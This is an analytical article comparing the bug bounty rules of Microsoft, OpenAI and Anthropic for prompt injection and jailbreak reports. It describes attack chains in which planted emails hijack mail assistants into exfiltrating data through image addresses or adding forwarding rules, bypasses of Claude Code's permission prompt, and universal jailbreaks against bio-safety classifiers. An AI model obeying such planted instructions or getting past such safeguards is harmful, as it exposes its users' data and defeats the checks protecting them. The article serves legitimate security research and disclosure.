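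This may be partly because the program originally covered only three types of flaw, all specific to AI. Techzine's *Microsoft increases bug bounty rewards for Copilot security vulnerabilities* reported that it expanded to 14 in early 2025. Most of the additions were conventional flaws. Before then, someone who used an injection to steal data or run code had to report it under one of the AI types. Now the serious outcomes have their own types, some with much higher awards, and Inference Manipulation is left with the lowest amounts in the table.

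### The price of an incomplete report

Until October 2026, Microsoft graded reports as high, medium or low quality. According to its *Example Report Submissions to the MSRC* (Microsoft Security Response Center), a low-quality report gave enough information to reproduce the flaw but had no reliable proof of concept. A medium-quality report added a proof of concept that worked reliably and contained nothing unnecessary. A high-quality report also explained the flaw correctly and in detail, including its root cause as far as possible. For a Critical Inference Manipulation flaw, Microsoft paid $8,000 for a high-quality report, $5,000 for a medium-quality one and $2,000 for a low-quality one.

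On 20 October 2026, Microsoft replaced the quality grades with two, complete and not complete. A complete report still earns $8,000, but an incomplete one earns only $800. Throughout the Copilot table, complete reports earn ten times as much as incomplete ones. A report that would previously have been graded low quality could earn $1,200 less. One graded medium could earn $3,000 more if it counts as complete, or $4,200 less if it doesn't.

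This change could reduce rewards for prompt injection reports in particular. Under the old definitions, a reliable proof of concept had to reproduce the flaw within a reasonable time, which is difficult when a model follows the injected instructions only on some attempts. If Microsoft treats an unreliable demonstration as incomplete, a report of a zero-click theft rated at $8,000 would earn less than a complete report of a Moderate flaw.

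Microsoft asks researchers to report a flaw as soon as they find it, and may pay part of the bounty for a report without a working exploit. If the researcher supplies the exploit within 90 days, Microsoft may pay more, but has no obligation to. Reporting early improves the chance of a reward because only the first eligible report of a flaw earns the bounty. But this is riskier when an injection has so far only changed a summary, because staff may classify it as a content issue and close the case. The researcher can then ask for one re-review within 30 days of the decision.

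### Exclusions that apply to working attacks

Microsoft has declined some findings against Copilot, and its terms provide several grounds for doing so even when an attack harms another user.

Microsoft excludes flaws that require "extensive or unlikely user actions". A flaw that requires the victim only to click a link in a summary is rated Important, but one that requires them to copy text, open another program and paste it there may earn nothing. Microsoft does not state how many steps would disqualify a flaw.

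Microsoft also excludes vulnerability patterns for which it is "actively investigating broad mitigations". For example, if its engineers are already working on a way to stop Copilot leaking data through images, a new injection that steals mail with an image could be excluded, even though nobody has reported that injection before. Outsiders have little way of knowing which patterns Microsoft is working on.

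Microsoft's general rules conflict over flaws the company has found itself. The eligibility criteria in the *Bounty Program Guidelines* exclude flaws "otherwise known by" the company. But under the FAQ on the same page, the first eligible report from outside still qualifies if Microsoft knows about the flaw internally but has not released a fix. A researcher could cite the second rule when requesting a re-review, but Microsoft's decision is final.

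Under the Copilot terms, flaws in an OpenAI model should be reported to OpenAI, but the program also covers third-party components of the service. These rules are compatible if the model is an exception, and Microsoft's general rules do exclude third-party flaws that another company's bounty already covers. With an injection, though, it is difficult to say whose flaw is involved. OpenAI may have trained the model that follows the instructions in the email, while Microsoft connected it to the mailbox and built the window that loads the image. Microsoft is more likely to keep a report about how the data gets out than one about the model's tendency to follow instructions.

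### Zero Day Quest

Microsoft has offered extra rewards through Zero Day Quest, a hacking event at its headquarters. The first live event ran by invitation from 3 March to 3 April 2025. Microsoft doubled the award for a prompt injection that exfiltrated a user's data without any interaction, provided the flaw was rated Critical or Important. It generally added 50% to awards for other Copilot flaws.

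These bonuses would raise the current awards for Inference Manipulation to $16,000 for a theft with no click and $6,000 for one that needed a click. The difference would be $10,000, compared with $4,000 outside the event. It could have been smaller in practice, because a separate 100% bonus covered leaks of sensitive data, such as emails or chats, between users or organisations. If Microsoft had applied that bonus to the theft that needed a click, the award would have been $8,000, reducing the difference to $8,000.

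Microsoft also offered $50,000 to the first person to read a particular test user's Copilot conversation history. Researchers could use any method the rules allowed, with or without prompt injection. Microsoft supplied the test user for this challenge. Outside such challenges, the event's rules encouraged researchers to create a few test accounts of their own to show that data could pass from one user to another.

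As part of the 2026 event, Microsoft ran a temporary program from 17 February to 18 March for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version of the assistant that works inside Outlook, Word, Teams and other workplace applications. Only event participants could earn awards. Because this version works inside an email program, it resembles the assistant in the mailbox example more closely than consumer Copilot does.

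The program's rewards differed from those of the standing one. Moderate findings earned nothing. Information Disclosure earned up to $8,000 for a Critical flaw and $4,000 for an Important one, the same as Inference Manipulation, so the choice between those labels did not affect the reward. A flaw that let an attacker steal someone's work email could earn $4,000 less than a comparable flaw in the consumer assistant, even though a workplace mailbox may also contain other people's secrets. Code Injection still earned up to $30,000.

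Microsoft also excluded flaws in "a user-created agent that has an insecure design or implementation". An agent here is an assistant that a customer has set up for a particular job. An employee might build one that reads messages from the public, searches the company's customer records and sends replies. A stranger could then send a message instructing it to reply with someone else's record. Microsoft can reasonably call this design insecure because it combines untrusted text, private data and a way to send that data out.

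That exclusion protects Microsoft from paying for every customer's mistakes. But the agent follows the stranger's instructions partly because its model can't reliably separate instructions from data, which is equally true of carefully designed agents. A researcher would have a stronger case after reproducing the theft in an agent with minimal permissions, or in Microsoft's own assistant, since the customer's choices would then explain less of the result.

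Zero Day Quest 2026 drew nearly 700 reports and paid $2.3 million in awards across Microsoft's cloud and AI products, according to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*. That averages about $3,300 per report submitted. The total does not show how much went to prompt injections.

Access to these events has depended partly on past success. Microsoft invited researchers from the top ten of several of its leaderboards, which then used points, to the 2025 event. From July 2026, it ranks researchers by the size of their bounty awards (Microsoft, 2026). If it keeps inviting people by rank, a few large awards could also give a researcher access to the next set of bonuses.

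### The Standard Award Policy

Researchers could no longer use the event's program for flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot after 18 March 2026. A flaw outside the specialised programs may still qualify for a smaller reward under the Standard Award Policy.

The policy follows a change that Microsoft announced in December 2025 in *Evolving our approach to coordinated security research*. Each bounty previously had a defined list of products, but all of Microsoft's online services are now in scope by default, including new ones from the day of their release. Microsoft promised awards for critical vulnerabilities with a "direct and demonstrable impact" on those services. The policy also covers vulnerabilities rated Important.

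Microsoft pays $5,000 for a complete report of a Critical flaw and $2,500 for an Important one. Incomplete reports earn $500 for Critical flaws and $250 for Important ones. Moderate flaws earn nothing. If no specialised program offered more, a zero-click theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot would earn $3,000 less than it could have as Inference Manipulation during the event.

The flaw must also lead to elevation of privilege, information disclosure, remote code execution or spoofing. Stolen mail is clearly information disclosure. An injection that deletes the victim's mail is harder to classify. It could be Critical on the AI scale, as a privileged action on another user's behalf, but tampering with data is not one of the four outcomes the policy lists, so the researcher would probably have to argue that the attacker gained the victim's privileges.

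Stage B, where a stranger's email makes the assistant report that a colleague has approved an invoice, could perhaps be reported as spoofing, because the attacker is in effect impersonating the colleague. However, the finding would still need a Critical or Important rating, and Microsoft's general rules exclude content-related issues from its bounties. The fallback therefore helps when an attack harms someone through a product that has no bounty of its own, but it does little for an injection that only produces a false answer.

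ITPro reported that by August 2026, Microsoft had received more than 300 additional reports under the wider scope and paid over $800,000 for flaws that would not previously have qualified. These figures cover all kinds of vulnerability. The payments average roughly $2,700 per report, close to the standard award for an Important flaw.

### Where content issues go

Researchers can still report a content issue through the portal they use for security flaws, where Microsoft asks them to select "AI derived harm" as the security impact. Microsoft assesses these reports under its responsible AI principles and pays no bounty for them, but it may publicly acknowledge a researcher whose report to the Copilot program leads to a fix.

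In 2023, Microsoft sent people whose findings affected only themselves to the product's feedback channel, much as Google does with content issues. Using one portal for both kinds of report has an advantage at stage B, where the researcher may not know whether a false summary is a sign of a more serious problem. Staff who receive the report could notice that the same planted email can also be used to reach the victim's files.

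Google preferred product feedback because it records the user's context and the model version. Microsoft gets some of this information from its bounty reports by asking researchers to type "/id" into Copilot and include the conversation ID that appears. During the 2026 event, it also asked them to mark the response with a thumbs down and enter the ID in the feedback box. A paid program can therefore collect context too. Microsoft does not pay for false answers because it does not consider them security flaws.

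## OpenAI: a harmful result that repeats at least half the time

OpenAI runs two public bounties through Bugcrowd, a company that hosts bounties for others. Its Security Bug Bounty pays for vulnerabilities in products such as ChatGPT. Its Safety Bug Bounty, launched on 25 March 2026, covers AI-specific risks of abuse and harm, even if they do not count as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). The safety program accepts indirect prompt injection only if the attack works at least 50% of the time. OpenAI calls this type of attack third-party prompt injection. Google and Microsoft leave reliability largely to their staff's judgement.

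### Two programs for overlapping flaws

The security program, the older of the two, rewarded 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and the launch of the safety program, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. Under an earlier version of its policy, from when the maximum reward was $20,000, OpenAI did not pay for the content of prompts and responses unless it had an additional "directly verifiable security impact". OpenAI reasoned that safety problems in a model are not discrete bugs that engineers can fix directly. It refused jailbreaks, malicious code that a model wrote on request, and cases where the model only pretended to run code, but it did reward prompt injections when researchers showed a realistic attack.

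The safety program can pay for reports of harmful actions by agents, AI products that act on the user's behalf, even if the attacker bypassed no access control. Suppose text on a web page causes an agent to send an insulting email to the user's employer. A security team might find no vulnerability, because the user had already allowed the agent to send email.

Staff from both programs triage reports and may move them between the two, depending on "scope and ownership". OpenAI asks researchers to send the security program any flaw that gives users access to features or data beyond their permissions. It is less clear where to report an injection that steals email, because the safety program lists data exfiltration but stolen email is also a verifiable security impact.

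#### Up to $7,500, or up to $172,000

The award could differ greatly depending on the program chosen. The safety program pays up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. To earn that much, a report must describe a severe issue that reproduces consistently and recommend clear steps to fix it. OpenAI has discretion over the amount.

The security program pays up to $30,000, before bonuses, for a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An exceptional critical flaw can earn $100,000, or about $172,000 with bonuses, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). OpenAI introduced these bonuses on 2 November 2026 and raised the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws. It had raised the maximum before bonuses from $20,000 to $100,000 in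 2025, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*.

OpenAI illustrated the increase with a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account after one click. The award would rise from $6,500 to $51,577, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*. Bonuses multiply the full $30,000 base by about 1.72, the same multiplier that raises $100,000 to $172,000. They reward loyalty to the program and work on priority campaigns, and a reproducible demonstration adds 15%. The base alone is four times the safety program's maximum.

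Actual awards can be much lower. Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, describes an attack by the firm Parameter Labs that used a shared ChatGPT link. When another signed-in user opened the link, the attacker could steal their private data or act on their behalf. The attack exploited a virtual keyboard in a mathematics library, a frame without the usual restrictions, and a YouTube address from which ChatGPT's page was allowed to load code. OpenAI paid $5,000, which Willison thought "a bit cheap". The attack did not require a model to obey planted text, so it avoided the main source of unreliability in prompt injection.

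OpenAI may owe Parameter Labs more, because it promised to pay the difference on bounties it awarded in the 30 days before the increase.

A few days after OpenAI's safety program opened, it had rewarded two reports, paying an average of $500, according to Quinn in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*. The security program's average over the previous three months was about $591. Two awards are too few to show whether the safety program pays less for comparable work.

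### Which attacks on agents qualify

The safety program's main category for prompt injection requires an attacker's text to "reliably hijack" a victim's agent and make it perform a harmful action or leak the user's sensitive information. SecurityWeek lists the browser Atlas, Codex and ChatGPT's connectors among the products in scope. Connectors link ChatGPT to other services, such as a user's email.

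The program also covers integrations that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to outside tools and data. Researchers who test these must follow the outside provider's terms of service as well as OpenAI's rules. A researcher might therefore have OpenAI's permission to attack an agent but not have permission to attack the mail service it reads.

OpenAI requires the harmful result to repeat at least 50% of the time for third-party prompt injection and data exfiltration. Its announcement gives no percentage for the other categories. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* describes program rules that require all reports to be "consistently reproducible". Researchers must use only their own test accounts as victims.

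In the mailbox example, the stolen mail at stages D and E and the forwarding rule at stage F all fit this category. OpenAI's announcement does not set different rewards for data theft and harmful actions, or for attacks with and without a click. It also does not specify whether the 50% includes the chance that a victim clicks. A researcher who plays the victim will presumably click every time, so the test would measure only the agent's behavior.

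The false memory at stage C could qualify if saving it counts as a harmful action. The researcher would have a stronger case if they showed that the memory later made the agent do something harmful, such as sending a payment to the wrong account. The false summary at stage B is less likely to qualify because the agent hasn't acted on the account or leaked anything.

OpenAI has a broader category for other potentially harmful actions by an agent. Reports in this category must indicate "plausible and material harm". That wording seems to cover harm that has not yet happened, so a report could qualify if the agent prepared a fraudulent payment but stopped before sending it. However, the rules also require a flaw that an attacker can abuse, so a report of an agent deleting a user's files by mistake, with no attacker involved, would probably not qualify.

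Some typed prompts can earn a reward even if they harm no user. For example, the program covers model output that reveals OpenAI's proprietary information about reasoning. Such output harms OpenAI itself, much as extracting the parameters of Google's models harms Google.

### Jailbreaks and the case-by-case exception

Jailbreaks are out of scope for the public program, although OpenAI runs private bounties for some, including those that produce dangerous biological information. The public program also pays nothing for results such as rude language or information that anyone can easily find with a search engine.

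OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw outside its listed categories if the flaw gives a direct path to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A dangerous jailbreak may fail the second condition, because fixing it may take months of further training. By contrast, suppose a shared conversation can display a planted message that appears to come from OpenAI's support staff and asks for the reader's password. The path to harm is short, and OpenAI could fix the flaw by labelling the message as someone else's text.

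The requirement for a discrete fix also applies to ordinary safety reports. ITPro reported that OpenAI will not pay for "general product improvements". A researcher who recommends training the model to ignore malicious emails might therefore be less likely to earn a reward than one who recommends that the agent ask the user before it adds a forwarding rule. Both changes could prevent the same attack, but the confirmation step is a specific change that staff can test.

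### What the 50% rule requires of a chain

An attack that needs several steps to succeed can fail even if each step usually works. If the steps succeed independently, the chance that the whole attack works is the product of their separate chances. For *n* steps that each work with probability *p*, this is *p*ⁿ, so *p* must be at least the *n*th root of 0.5 for the attack to work at least half the time.

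| Number of links | Chain's success rate if each link works 80% of the time | Rate each link needs for the chain to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% |
| 2 | 64% | 71% |
| 3 | 51% | 79% |
| 4 | 41% | 84% |
| 5 | 33% | 87% |

OpenAI requires the harmful result to repeat at least 50% of the time. A typical prompt injection has four links that must all work, so if they are equally reliable, each must work about 84% of the time. If each link works only 80% of the time, a three-link chain succeeds about 51% of the time, but a four-link chain succeeds only about 41% of the time and misses the threshold.

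The steps of an attack are rarely equally reliable. An image loader that accepts any web address will normally work every time, as will a mail tool that needs no confirmation. If every other step always works, the model has to follow the injected instructions only half the time to meet OpenAI's rule. The rule is harder to meet when the attack depends on several decisions by the model. To steal a password from another message, for example, an agent might have to follow the instructions in a planted email, search for the right message, copy the password correctly and put it in an image address.

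A researcher can make the attack more reliable by asking the agent to do less. For example, the agent could leak the message already on the screen instead of searching the whole mailbox, which would expose less data but be more likely to meet the 50% threshold.

#### Why multiplying the links can mislead

The links in a chain may not be independent. If a model accepts a planted email's claim to come from the company's compliance department, it may then follow every later instruction in that email. In other sessions it may reject the claim and do nothing. If four links each work 80% of the time and always fail in the same sessions, the chain succeeds 80% of the time, compared with 41% if the links were independent.

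The links can also fail in different sessions. An assistant that reads more messages is more likely to find the planted one, but may be less likely to follow it among the other text. If no two of the four links ever failed in the same session, each would ruin a different 20% of attempts, and the chain would work only 20% of the time. The chain's success rate could therefore be anywhere from 20% to 80%.

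Multiplying the success rates of an attack's steps gives the right overall rate if the researcher measures each step only in attempts where all the earlier steps worked. It is simpler to run the whole attack repeatedly and count how often the harm occurs. This is also closer to what OpenAI asks for, because the 50% threshold applies to the hijacking and its harmful result. Measuring each step separately is still useful for finding the one that fails most often.

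An attack's success rate also depends on what the victim asks the agent to do. OpenAI describes an email attack that outside researchers reported in 2025. The planted text contained a claim that the assistant had full authorisation to retrieve employee profiles and an instruction to submit a name and address to a supposed compliance system. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked for deep research on that day's emails. That rate would just meet the current threshold, but a request for a short summary might have produced a different one.

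OpenAI's announcement does not specify which request researchers should use. Researchers have an incentive to choose one that suits the attack, so a credible report would include several requests that real users might make.

### How many attempts make the claim credible

OpenAI's announcement does not specify a number of trials, and neither ITPro nor SecurityWeek mentions one in its coverage of the rules. One success in two attempts is a 50% success rate, but it is very weak evidence that the attack is reliable.

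If the true rate is exactly 50% and the attempts are independent, the chance of exactly *k* successes in *n* attempts is the number of ways to choose which *k* succeed, divided by 2ⁿ. Ten attempts have 1,024 possible sequences, and 56 of them contain eight or more successes, so that result would occur about 5.5% of the time. Nine or more successes in ten attempts would occur about 1.1% of the time, and 15 or more in 20 about 2.1%.

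A researcher who reports nine successes in ten has good evidence that the true rate is above 50%. But OpenAI asks for a rate of at least 50%, so an attack that works exactly half the time should qualify. If staff required eight successes in ten, they would reject such an attack almost 95% of the time. Requiring only five in ten would reject fewer qualifying attacks, but would also let in some whose true rate is well below 50%.

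| True success rate | Chance of 5 or more in 10 | Chance of 8 or more in 10 | Chance of 15 or more in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 0.2% | Less than 0.1% |
| 50% | 62% | 5.5% | 2.1% |
| 70% | 95% | 38% | 42% |
| 80% | 99% | 68% | 80% |
| 90% | Over 99.9% | 93% | 99% |

Researchers are therefore safer aiming for a success rate well above 50%. An attack with a true rate of 90% will usually pass any of these tests, but one at 70% could easily fail the stricter two.

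These figures hold only if the researcher chose the attack before counting. In practice, people try many wordings and keep the best. Suppose someone tests 20 wordings ten times each, and every one has a true success rate of 30%. The chance that at least one succeeds five or more times is about 96%. The researcher could report that wording in good faith, and OpenAI's staff would probably find that it succeeds less than half the time. To avoid this, the researcher can pick the best wording, then test it again from scratch and report every new attempt.

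Each attempt should also start in a fresh session. If the agent remembers an earlier attempt, ten successes may be little more than one success that carried over. Recording the model version and dates also helps, since a model update halfway through could change the success rate.

### The case for the threshold

The 50% rule makes triage feasible. If an attack works half the time, staff who try it five times have a 97% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. If it works 10% of the time, they need 29 attempts for a 95% chance. Google's staff have struggled to reproduce attacks that work only sometimes, and a published threshold prevents some disputes between researchers and staff over whether such attacks qualify.

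The 50% threshold also helps engineers check a fix. If a change did nothing, an attack that worked half the time would have about a 0.1% chance of failing ten times in a row, so ten straight failures are unlikely to be luck. An attack that worked 10% of the time would have about a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row.

Reliable attacks are also more dangerous in some circumstances. For example, an attacker who wants a particular executive's email may have only a few chances before someone notices. OpenAI might reasonably want outside researchers to concentrate on reliable attacks, particularly as it says its own testing already discovers new attack strategies before they appear in real attacks.

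### The case against it

An unreliable attack can still harm many people if the attacker sends it widely. An attack that works 10% of the time needs five times as many recipients as one at the 50% threshold to produce the same number of victims, but sending more email costs very little.

Repetition can also make an unreliable attack work against one person. If each planted email independently has a 10% chance of success, there is a 52% chance that at least one of seven succeeds. A researcher could argue that the seven emails are a single attack that meets the rule. OpenAI's announcement does not define an attempt, so staff would have to decide whether the emails count as one. The 52% figure is probably too high, because a model that rejects an email once may be likely to reject a near-identical one later.

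The 50% threshold is the same for every harm in the category. Under a strict reading, an attack that exposes an entire mailbox 40% of the time earns nothing, while one that exposes a single message 60% of the time can earn a reward. Google's older abuse rules instead used a grid of impact and probability, so a severe harm could make up for a lower chance of success.

The 50% threshold could also delay reports. The earlier version of the security program's policy asked researchers to report vulnerabilities promptly, and the safety program largely follows the security program's rules. But someone with an attack that works 30% of the time has a reason to keep it private while making it more reliable. Meanwhile, the flaw stays open, and another researcher might report it first.

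As models improve, fewer attacks will reach a fixed threshold. In OpenAI's tests of its three GPT-5.6 models, indirect injections succeeded between 2.94% and 3.77% of the time on average, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). A few attacks may still work often enough to qualify, since a low average can include them, but the figures suggest that many of the rest succeed far less than 50% of the time. OpenAI evidently considers failures at these rates worth measuring.

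The triage argument is also weaker for a company that tests its models automatically. OpenAI generated the direct attacks in its GPT-5.6 tests with GPT-Red, a model built to attack other models. If staff can automate a reported attack in a similar way, 100 attempts may not take much more of their time than ten. If the attack works 10% of the time, 100 attempts would almost certainly produce at least one success. OpenAI could then accept less reliable attacks when the harm is severe, provided the researcher supplied a log of every attempt.

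Until it does, a researcher with an unreliable attack might do better to report the software flaw that lets the data out. If ChatGPT loaded images from any address, for example, the researcher could show that the loader sends data to an outside server every time the model produces such an image, even if the injection works on only one attempt in ten. OpenAI could still require a realistic way for an attacker to trigger the flaw. But the researcher would have identified a discrete fix, and if staff accepted the report as a security vulnerability, the $7,500 limit would no longer apply.

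## Anthropic: one bounty for flaws in code, another for jailbreaks

Anthropic pays for some jailbreaks, but not through its public bug bounty. That program opened on HackerOne on 7 May 2026 and covers vulnerabilities in the company's infrastructure and code. It excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, which Anthropic asks people to report by email.

The policy does not mention prompt injection. If a researcher uses a planted email to steal someone's messages through Claude, staff could classify the theft as a flaw in Anthropic's code, which earns a reward, or as an issue with the model's responses, which does not.

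### Whether prompt injection is in scope

An attack that sends stolen data out through an image involves both a flaw in code and the model's behaviour, so two researchers could describe the same attack differently. One might report that the chat window loads images from any address, which is a flaw in code. The other might report that Claude obeyed instructions in an email, which Anthropic may treat as a matter of model behaviour.

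Anthropic's previous policy was less favourable to prompt injections. It belonged to a disclosure program that did not pay for reports, and it excluded "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" (Anthropic, 2026). Planting instructions to see whether Claude follows them is adversarial testing, so staff could have rejected a report of an injection because of the method, regardless of what was stolen. The new policy drops that phrase and excludes only issues with the model's content and responses. This suggests that the result now matters more than the method, although Anthropic may only have meant to shorten the list of exclusions. Its staff had already faced the same question over a report of files stolen through Claude. As of mid-June 2026, HackerOne listed no later version of the policy.

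The policy's notes on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also suggest that injections can qualify. Anthropic accepts reports of ways to bypass the agent's permission prompt and run commands. A remote attacker would usually need planted text to start such an attack.

Anthropic also excludes social engineering, including phishing. A planted email that deceives only a model is not phishing in the usual sense. But at stage D of the mailbox example, the victim has to click a link, which staff could compare to an ordinary phishing link. Stage E avoids this problem because the theft requires no click.

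If Anthropic ran the mailbox assistant, the misbehaviour at stage A and the false summary at stage B would be issues with the model's responses. The false memory at stage C would be as hard to classify as it is at Microsoft. The forwarding rule at stage F would be easier to present as a flaw in code, because engineers could fix it by adding a confirmation step.

The policy text gives no reward amount for any of these outcomes. It distinguishes core from non-core products, but lists amounts only for two minor kinds of report, which earn $100 each.

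Anthropic treats a feature in research preview or beta as non-core for a month after its release. A researcher who finds a flaw in the first week might earn more by waiting to report it. If a core flaw paid twice as much, waiting would make sense only when the chance of someone else reporting it first was below 50%.

### How the rules treat chains

Anthropic wants one vulnerability per report, unless the researcher needs to chain several to demonstrate impact. Suppose a researcher finds that an assistant loads images from any address and also follows instructions in email. Neither flaw does much harm alone, so they belong in one report. If the researcher also finds that the assistant can open files its user never shared, that flaw is harmful on its own and belongs in a separate report, which might earn a separate bounty. The policy does not specify whether a chain earns more than its most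 serious vulnerability would alone.

Several vulnerabilities with one underlying cause earn a single bounty. For prompt injection, the number of bounties therefore depends on how staff define the cause. If the cause is that models can't reliably separate instructions from data, every injection shares it, and Anthropic would pay only for the first report. Defining the cause as whatever engineers have to change would be more workable. Three planted emails that leak data through the same image loader would then earn one bounty, while one theft through the image loader and another through a mail tool would earn two.

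Microsoft allows up to 10 awards when the same flaw needs separate fixes in several products. Anthropic's rule gives researchers less reason to look for the same flaw in other products, unless staff accept that the flaw has a separate cause in each one.

A report must include a working proof of concept and enough detail for staff to reproduce the flaw. Anthropic may close theoretical reports written by automated scanners or AI. Unlike OpenAI, it does not set a minimum success rate, but reliability still affects who gets paid, because when two people report the same flaw, the first report wins only if staff can fully reproduce it. A researcher who submits an injection that works one time in ten could lose the bounty to someone who submits a reliable version a week later.

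#### Reports worth $100

Anthropic may pay $100, at its discretion, for a report that only leads it to add a security risk to its documentation. Prompt injection reports are especially likely to end this way because the company might decide that the product works as intended and just warn users about the risk. To avoid this, a researcher could identify something that engineers can change without removing the feature, such as a missing confirmation step.

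Anthropic may also pay $100 when it coordinates a fix that another company makes. If the flaw that lets an attacker steal email is in another company's connector, for example, a researcher who demonstrates the complete theft might receive $100.

#### Claude Code during the repair

Anthropic is working on a broader fix for attacks that bypass Claude Code's permission prompt to run commands. It still welcomes reports, but will probably close a report as a duplicate if the new fix will cover the attack. A researcher who is the first to find a particular bypass may therefore earn nothing.

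Microsoft also excludes patterns it is already working on, but Anthropic names the area, so researchers can work on something else until the repair is finished. However, this gives them less reason to look for bypasses the repair will miss.

Anthropic also rejects reports of some attacks that work when Claude Code is set to accept edits automatically. In this mode, Claude Code can change any file in its working folder, and other software may then run those files. For example, planted text could make it alter a script that runs the next time the user builds the project. The attacker's code would then run on the user's machine, but Anthropic considers this the responsibility of the user who turned the mode on.

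### Proving a theft without taking anyone's data

Anthropic asks researchers to prove that an attack works, but also limits how far they can take it. They must not exploit a flaw beyond what is "minimally required to reasonably prove" that it exists, attack accounts that aren't their own, or "exfiltrate, download, or otherwise retain" any data they collect. These rules make data exfiltration awkward to demonstrate, because proving it means showing that data left the system.

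A researcher can satisfy both requirements by playing both parts and stealing something worthless:

1. The researcher sets up one account for the attacker and one for the victim. Anthropic requires a HackerOne email address for any account created for testing.
2. In the victim's mailbox, the researcher puts an invented message containing a random 20-digit code.
3. The attacker's account sends the planted email, and the researcher asks the victim's assistant for something ordinary, such as a summary of the day's mail.
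4. If the code arrives at a server the researcher controls, the test stops there.
5. The researcher repeats the request with a harmless email in place of the planted one, to confirm that the code stays in the mailbox.
6. The report includes the server's record of the code, and the researcher deletes the remaining copies once staff have reproduced the attack.

A 20-digit code has 10²⁰ possible values, so the model could not plausibly have guessed it. This rules out the model having invented convincing private data. The harmless email shows that the planted instructions caused the leak. Nobody else's account or data is involved.

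Taken literally, the ban on exfiltrating collected data would forbid even this test. But the rule also explains what to do after accidentally accessing data, which suggests it is about other people's information. Anthropic invites questions about whether research fits its policy, so a cautious researcher could ask before starting.

The same setup can demonstrate an unauthorised action. At stage F, the planted email could add a rule that forwards the victim's mail to the researcher's other address. One invented message would be enough to show that the rule works, and the researcher could then remove the rule.

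It is harder to prove how serious a flaw is. Anthropic's limit refers to what a researcher needs to prove that a flaw exists, which may not be enough to show its full impact. For example, stealing one code from an email does not show that the same attack can reach stored files or old conversations. The researcher could put the first code in the most sensitive place they expect the attack to reach. Testing more codes might exceed the limit but would carry little risk, because the data is invented.

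Some flaws expose data that a researcher can't replace with dummy data, such as a random stranger's conversation. In that case, the researcher should stop, tell Anthropic about the access and keep none of the data. Anthropic also requires researchers to add their HackerOne username to their requests, which should help its staff find the access in their records.

Flaws in GitHub Actions, automated jobs that run when someone changes or comments on a code repository, present a similar difficulty. Anthropic treats these flaws as non-core unless the researcher shows that they affect something core, which can raise the award. But showing this may involve Anthropic's own systems, where researchers can't set up a dummy victim. They could show that the job exposes a key and let Anthropic check what the key gives access to. Using the key would be stronger proof, but could break the rule against unnecessary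 exploitation.

### Bounties for universal jailbreaks

When Anthropic announced a bounty for jailbreaks in August 2024, it already ran an invitation-only program that rewarded reports of safety issues in its released models, according to its *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*. So Axios may have been overstating when it reported in *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) that no tech company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot output.

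The new awards were for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that reliably make a model break its rules across a wide range of requests. A narrow jailbreak depends on the details of a particular question. Anthropic counted a jailbreak as universal if it made the model answer a set number of specific harmful questions. The top award was $15,000, which Anthropic (2025) raised to $25,000 for a campaign that tested unreleased safeguards on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

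The current program pays up to $35,000 for each novel universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026). The jailbreak must get past Constitutional Classifiers, a system that uses a list of principles to decide which content to allow. Accepted applicants receive a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a test version of Anthropic's most advanced model, with its current classifiers. Staff use a rubric to grade how detailed and accurate the answers are, and the award depends on the grade. Because the rubric is private, a researcher whose technique produces vague answers to every question can't easily predict what it will earn.

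OpenAI has run similar campaigns since July 2025. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) asked for one prompt that could get ChatGPT Agent to answer ten biological and chemical safety questions, starting from a clean chat. The *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) also required that the prompt not trigger moderation. In April 2026, the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the questions to five. OpenAI (2026) then turned the campaign into an ongoing private program and doubled the award.

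| Start | Company | Model tested | What the jailbreak must do | Top award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Anthropic | Unreleased safeguards | Answer a set number of harmful questions | $15,000 |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Work across topics related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | $25,000 |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | ChatGPT Agent | Answer ten questions with one prompt | $25,000 |
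| September 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 | Answer ten questions with one prompt, without triggering moderation | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | Answer five questions with one prompt, without triggering moderation | $25,000, later $50,000 |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 | Defeat a fixed biosafety challenge | $50,000 |
| Current | Anthropic | Its most advanced model | Answer a set of biological questions in detail | $35,000 |

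OpenAI's 2025 campaigns offered $25,000 to the first person to get all ten answers with a single prompt, and $10,000 to the first team to get them with several prompts. The model would have revealed the same ten answers in both cases, so the extra $15,000 was for finding one prompt that worked on all ten questions. Such a prompt is easier for other people to copy, and it may also work on questions that nobody has tested.

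It is also much harder to find. If a prompt gets a satisfactory answer to each question 90% of the time, and the results are independent, it will get satisfactory answers to all of ten questions in about 35% of attempts, and to all of five in about 59%. The 2026 test was therefore probably easier to pass than the earlier ones, unless OpenAI chose harder questions or the model was better at refusing them.

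Anthropic pays for every novel universal jailbreak, so its staff have to decide whether each successful prompt is really a different jailbreak from earlier ones. OpenAI avoided that decision by offering its main award only to the first winner.

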